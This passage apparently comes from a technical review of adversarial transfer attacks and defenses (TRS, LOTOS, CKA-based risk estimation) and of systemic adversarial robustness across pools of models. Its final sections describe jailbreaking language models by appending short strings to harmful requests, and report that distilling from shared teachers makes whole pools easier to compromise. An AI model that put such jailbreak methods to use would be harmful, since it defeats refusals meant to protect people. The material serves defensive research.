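The TRS paper tested its defense against transfer attacks built on ordinary ensembles of three, five and eight models. Each image was attacked 18 times, once for every combination of the three ensembles, three random starts and two loss functions, and the defense failed on that image if any attempt succeeded. On MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.4, the TRS ensemble still classified more than 85% of images correctly. The next best defense, DVERGE, classified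 20.2% correctly. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 0.06, TRS classified more than 25% correctly, and every other method less than 6%.

An experiment that removed parts of the penalty tests the theory more directly. The figures below are for MNIST, with an attacker who had full access to the ensemble and took 50 steps with a budget of 0.1.

| Penalty used in training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
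| Gradient similarity only | 0.0% |
| Similarity, plus gradient length at the training picture | 73.4% |
| Similarity, plus the greatest gradient length nearby (TRS) | 93.0% |

Dissimilar gradients alone gave no protection, as the argument about two closely spaced zigzag boundaries suggests. An earlier defense called GAL also reduced gradient similarity without making the models smoother, and attacks still transferred easily among them. The theory explained why this obvious defense could fail and indicated that the models also needed to be smoother.

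It's harder to say how much of the protection comes from reduced transfer. Small gradients make each model harder to fool individually, so an ensemble can withstand attacks better even if its members share weaknesses. Yang and colleagues report that both the smoothness and similarity terms matter, with smoothness contributing slightly more.

The bound also could not have predicted the 85% on MNIST. A change of 0.4 to each of 784 pixel values has a Euclidean length of 11.2. With perpendicular gradients and ℓ_min = 1, the bound applies at that distance only if no loss gradient is longer than about 0.05. The surrogates in this test were ordinary ensembles. Springer and colleagues later found that slightly robust surrogates can produce much better transfer attacks, so an attacker could probably make the test harder by using them.

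### When safer models fail together

*LOTOS* (2024) found that lowering the *Lipschitz constant* of every model in an ensemble made the individual models more robust but increased the rate at which attacks transferred between them. The Lipschitz constant is the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in the input, so lowering it makes the model less sensitive to its input.

The two effects can offset each other. Suppose, hypothetically, that an attack fools its surrogate 90% of the time and that 30% of those successes transfer to a second model. The attack then fools both models at once 27% of the time. If training lowers the surrogate's failure rate to 60% but raises the transfer rate to 50%, the attack fools both 30% of the time, slightly more often than before, even though the surrogate is much safer.

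Many layers multiply their input by a matrix, which amplifies some directions more than others. LOTOS training pushes the most amplified directions in one model's layer toward right angles with those in the corresponding layer of another model. A perturbation that strongly affects one model should then affect the other only weakly. In ensembles of ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, LOTOS raised accuracy under transfer attacks by 6 percentage points. Combining it with earlier defenses improved their accuracy under attack by up to 10.7 points.

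This is compatible with the advice in *TRS* to make models smoother, although the two may seem to conflict. The papers define smoothness differently. The score of a steep linear classifier, for example, is perfectly smooth in the sense of β but has a large Lipschitz constant. In practice the methods overlap, because the TRS penalty on gradient length also limits how fast a model's loss can change. *TRS* shows that separating the models' gradients isn't enough without limiting their sensitivity. *LOTOS* adds that models with limited sensitivity still need to be separated from one another. Both results are consistent with the bounds, because smoothness ties transfer more closely to gradient similarity.

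The extra transfer between less sensitive models can be useful. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) presents both LOTOS and a method for making a trained model forget some of its training data. The method fine-tunes the model on adversarial examples of the pictures it should forget, and it works better if those examples would also fool a model retrained without the pictures.

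A defender with only one model can't ensure that its gradients differ from those of an unknown attacker's model. Zimmer and Karame instead studied ordinary training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the weights. A lower learning rate helped against transfer attacks, but a higher one improved robustness by up to 28% against attackers who repeatedly query the model and learn from its answers. Lowering the learning rate to resist transfer attacks may therefore make the model more vulnerable to query-based ones. The theory of transfer doesn't address this tradeoff because it covers only attackers who never query the target.

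### Estimating the risk to a known target

Unlike attackers, defenders can inspect the target model. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) proposes using this access to choose surrogate models for testing. Because nobody can try every perturbation, the tester picks some surrogates that resemble the target and some that don't, attacks the target with adversarial examples generated on both groups, and uses regression to estimate the overall risk. The tester measures resemblance with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks' internal values respond to the same inputs.

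CKA suits this purpose in one respect, because its standard version ignores rotations of a hidden layer. It would score the two rotated networks in Gupta and colleagues' argument as identical, and perturbations of the input image do transfer fully between them. But CKA gives the same value in both directions, while transfer rates can differ greatly by direction, as Liu and colleagues found with ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet. CKA also doesn't depend on the attack, yet Mamede and colleagues found that shared architecture mattered most under one attack and shared pretraining under another. A regression fitted to one attack may therefore mispredict the risk from another.

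Testing with both similar and dissimilar surrogates is sensible in any case, because testing only the closest matches would provide no evidence about attackers who use less similar models.

### How many attacks would break a whole pool?

A company or government may depend on many models, and an average transfer rate doesn't show how easily someone could compromise most of them. If attacks fool half the models in a pool on average, one group might share a weakness while the rest are safe, or every model might fail under some attacks and not others. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting the attacks instead of averaging transfer rates.

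They define *systemic adversarial robustness* (SAR) for one input and a pool of M models. Let k\* be the smallest number of different perturbed inputs, all within the budget, that together fool at least a share 1 − δ of the models. Then

SAR = k\*/M.

A model counts as compromised if at least one of the inputs fools it. If a single input fools the required share of models, SAR has its lowest value, 1/M. If no set of inputs can fool that share, SAR is 1 by definition.

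Suppose a pool has six models and the attacker can find three adversarial examples.

| Adversarial example | Models it fools |
|---|---|
| P | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Q | 1, 2, 5 |
| R | 3, 4, 6 |

One example can fool half the pool. Q and R together fool all six models, so SAR for the whole pool is 2/6. P has the best transfer rate but isn't part of that pair.

Finding the smallest set is a version of the *set cover* problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a greedy search that attacks all the models together, sets aside those it has fooled, and repeats this on the rest until it reaches the target share. For image classifiers, each round is an ordinary ensemble attack that raises the average loss over the remaining models. In the example, the search would choose P, then Q, then R, and return 3/6 instead of 2/6.

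They prove a limit on how far the search can go wrong. Let τ be the number of models the attacker must fool. Suppose each joint attack fools at least a share α of the remaining models that the best possible input would fool. The number of attacks found, k̂, then satisfies

k\* ≤ k̂ ≤ (1 + ln τ / α) · k\*.

If k\* inputs together fool every model, at least one of them must fool at least 1/k\* of the models that remain. Each round of the search therefore fools at least α/k\* of the remaining models, and after about (k\*/α) · ln τ rounds, the number remaining falls below one.

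This guarantee is weak for the small pools in the experiments. With eight models and perfect joint attacks, the factor is 3.08, so if three attacks were enough, the search could return as many as nine without contradicting the theorem, even though eight are always enough if every model is vulnerable to some attack. A related result is easier to use. For any fixed number of attacks, those chosen by the search fool at least 1 − e^(−α) times as many models as the best choice would, which is 63% with perfect joint attacks and 39% if α is 0.5.

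However, nobody can observe α, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that no efficient attack is likely to guarantee any value above zero. They therefore treat the theorem as a way to separate error from the attack and error from the search, not as a certificate. Both errors make the pool look safer than it is, because a weak attack or a poor search finds too many inputs.

SAR also differs from the success rate of a transfer attack. The tester has full access to every model in the pool, so a low SAR shows that the models share weaknesses, but not that an attacker who had access to only some of them would find those weaknesses.

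### Models that learned from the same teacher

In their first experiment, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compared three pools of 20 MNIST classifiers. The networks in one pool differed only in their random starting weights, another pool also varied the training, and the third varied the architecture as well. SAR was highest in the most varied pool. This fits the idea of shared weaknesses, but that pool had 16 convolutional networks and the other two had none, so some of the difference may come from how hard those networks are to fool individually.

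They then studied *distillation*, in which a model learns from another model's outputs. A ResNet-18 labeled 240,000 pictures of digits, and 20 varied networks trained on those labels. At a target share of 85%, the number of attacks needed fell substantially, but the success rate of attacks on individual models hardly changed, so a defender who monitored only individual models would have missed the drop.

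The result was similar for language models. The attacker adds a short string of text to a harmful request, and a model counts as compromised if a separate classifier judges its answer harmful. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained two pools on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1 and then on text from Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how many attacks their search needed to compromise every model, averaged across 100 kinds of harmful request.

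| Pool | Before distillation | After DeepSeek-R1 | After both teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

In a third pool of ten small models, SAR at a target share of 85% fell by 15.0% after training on DeepSeek-R1's text, while individual robustness fell by 5.3%.

The results don't yet show that the common teacher caused the decline. Further training of any kind can weaken a language model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. A model that complies with the original request counts as compromised without any attack, so weaker refusals could lower the count even if the models shared no new weakness. For the ten small models, individual robustness fell much less, so weaker refusals are less likely to be the full explanation. The cause is also uncertain for the digit classifiers, which shared a new set of training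 pictures as well as a teacher.

A control pool would help to separate these causes. All the models in one pool could learn from a single teacher, and each model in the control pool from a different teacher, with the same inputs and amount of training in both pools. If SAR fell much further in the first pool, the common teacher would be the likely cause.
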